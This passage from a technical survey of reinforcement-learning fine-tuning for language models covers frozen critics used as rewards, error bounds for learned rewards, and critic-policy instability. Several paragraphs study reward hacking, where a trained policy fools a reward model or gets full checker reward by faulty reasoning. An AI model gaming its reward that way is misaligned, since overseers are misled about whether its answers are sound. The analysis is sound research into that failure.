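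*Unlocking the Critic* reports a better result with a frozen critic. It takes a policy and a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, freezes and calibrates the critic, and continues training the policy with the critic's value as the only reward. Rounded to 0 or 1, this reward worked as well as the true labels for responses of up to 5,120 tokens.

The rounding may matter a great deal. If the odd text in the example gets a supplied reward of 1 instead of 1.5, exact updates keep its odds against the correct answer at 1 to 500 forever, and the true reward approaches 0.998. With a right-or-wrong score, the policy earns no more for fooling the judge than for answering correctly. The same is true of automatic checkers, which partly supports Yuan and colleagues, who dropped the reference penalty because a rule-based reward "cannot be hacked in the same way" as a reward model.

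The protection is weakest on hard problems. Suppose a model finds a valid solution once in 10,000 attempts and reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning once in 1,000. Exact updates preserve this ratio too, so the trained model would get the checker's full reward on every attempt but reason correctly in only one of eleven. This is possible because the checker of Yuan and colleagues tests only the final answer. Trained models also reached the right answer by faulty reasoning on two of the six AIME problems for which Yang Yue, Chen and colleagues read the reasoning.

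### Bounds for a learned linear reward

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) prove results for a learner that estimates the reward from human preferences. The data are n pairs of responses, each labeled with the preferred response. The probability that one response is preferred over another is a logistic function of the difference between their true rewards. The learner fits a reward that is linear in d_R known features, then finds the log-linear policy that maximizes this reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy μ.

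They allow the true reward to be nonlinear. Let ε_app be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best linear approximation. If the optimization is exact, the loss in true reward is at most, up to constants and logarithms in the middle term,

$$D\;+\;\Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\;+\;2\,\epsilon_{\text{app}}$$

The first term, D, is the loss due to the KL penalty. It is at most β times the KL divergence of the best policy from μ. If μ gives the best response to each prompt a probability of 1%, the divergence is 4.6, so with a penalty coefficient β of 0.02, D is at most about 0.09.

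The second term comes from limited data. Λ_R is large if the preference pairs rarely differ in some direction of the feature space. With 4,096-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1, Λ_R is at least about 32, because the data have to cover all 4,096 directions. Reducing the second term to 0.1 then takes about 400 million preference pairs, even if every other constant is 1.

More data does not reduce the last term. Its factor of 2 comes from the two reward errors in the inequality above, each of which is at most ε_app. Because ε_app is a maximum over all responses, it includes errors on text that the reference policy would almost never write. In the example with odd text, the average error under the base model is 0.0015, but the largest is 1.5, which gives a bound of 3 on the loss. This bound is uninformative when true rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the loss then cannot exceed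 1.

Nika and colleagues compare this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's bound has d_P/(βn) in place of √(d_R/n), where d_P is the number of policy features. The extra error from a nonlinear reward is the smaller of 2ε_app and a term proportional to β, so it can vanish if β shrinks like 1/√n. This requires the best log-linear policy to be close to the truly optimal regularized one, so the analysis assumes a good fit for the policy instead of the reward. The analysis of reward learning also does not cover PPO. It assumes a fixed set of preference data and either an exact optimizer or a variant of the natural policy gradient.

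### Why separate guarantees do not add up

Suppose a theorem limits the optimization error to 0.1, and separate tests measure errors of 0.1 in the reward model and 0.1 in the critic. The total loss can still exceed 0.3, because the inequality requires the overrating under the final policy, while the test measured it under an earlier one. This change of policy can multiply an error by as much as the largest importance ratio between the two policies. In the example with odd text, the probability of that text rises from 0.001 to 0.856, and the overrating also grows by a factor of 856.

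The critic and the policy can also fail to converge when trained together, even if each would converge on its own, because each one's errors affect the other. Suppose each round of training halves the critic's error when the policy is fixed, and the policy would converge if the critic were exact. Suppose also that, when both learn, a critic error of e misdirects the policy enough to change the true values by up to 0.6e. The critic's next error can then reach 0.5e + 0.6e = 1.1e, and after 50 rounds it can be 117 times as large as at the start.

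Experiments show such interactions too. Qi and colleagues repeated their stability test for DPPO with a learned critic. At λ = 1, PPO collapsed and DPPO was stable. Lowering λ to 0.99 made DPPO unstable, and restricting the critic's output to between 0 and 1 restored stability. The stability of the policy update therefore depended on the advantage estimate, which in turn depended on the critic's last layer.

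The ablations in *VAPO* support the same conclusion. The method makes seven changes to PPO and raises the AIME score from 5 to 60, a gain of 55 points. Removing the changes one at a time lowers the score by 49, 27, 15, 14, 7, 6 and 5 points, which adds up to 123. Several of the changes evidently work only in combination with others, so no change has a fixed contribution that could be established by analyzing it separately.

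Reward errors also shift the group average. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) points out that one extreme score from a reward model distorts the advantages of all the other responses. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, but the reward model scores the last one 10. The group mean rises from 0.5 to about 3, and GRPO's advantages become −0.5, −0.6, −0.6 and +1.7. The best response now gets nearly the same penalty as the third best. With a critic as the baseline, the faulty score would not have changed the other three advantages in that batch.

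An automatic checker's mistakes can get extra weight in a similar way. If a group of eight contains a single accepted response, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.6, compared with 1 for each accepted response when half the group is accepted. Groups with a single accepted response are most common on hard problems, where an accepted response is also most likely to be a lucky answer.

The theorems of Nika and colleagues require independent data for reward learning and policy optimization, and the paper suggests splitting the preference data into two batches. But if developers collect new preferences on the trained policy's responses to retrain the reward model, the new data set depends on the first reward model's errors, and splitting it does not restore independence.

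Su and colleagues make the same point about PPO's own parts, so they analyze them together. In their theorem, a single factor amplifies all the errors, and it grows as the policy and critic become more strongly coupled. But they assume the reward is fixed and correct, so their analysis leaves out the feedback between the policy and a learned reward.
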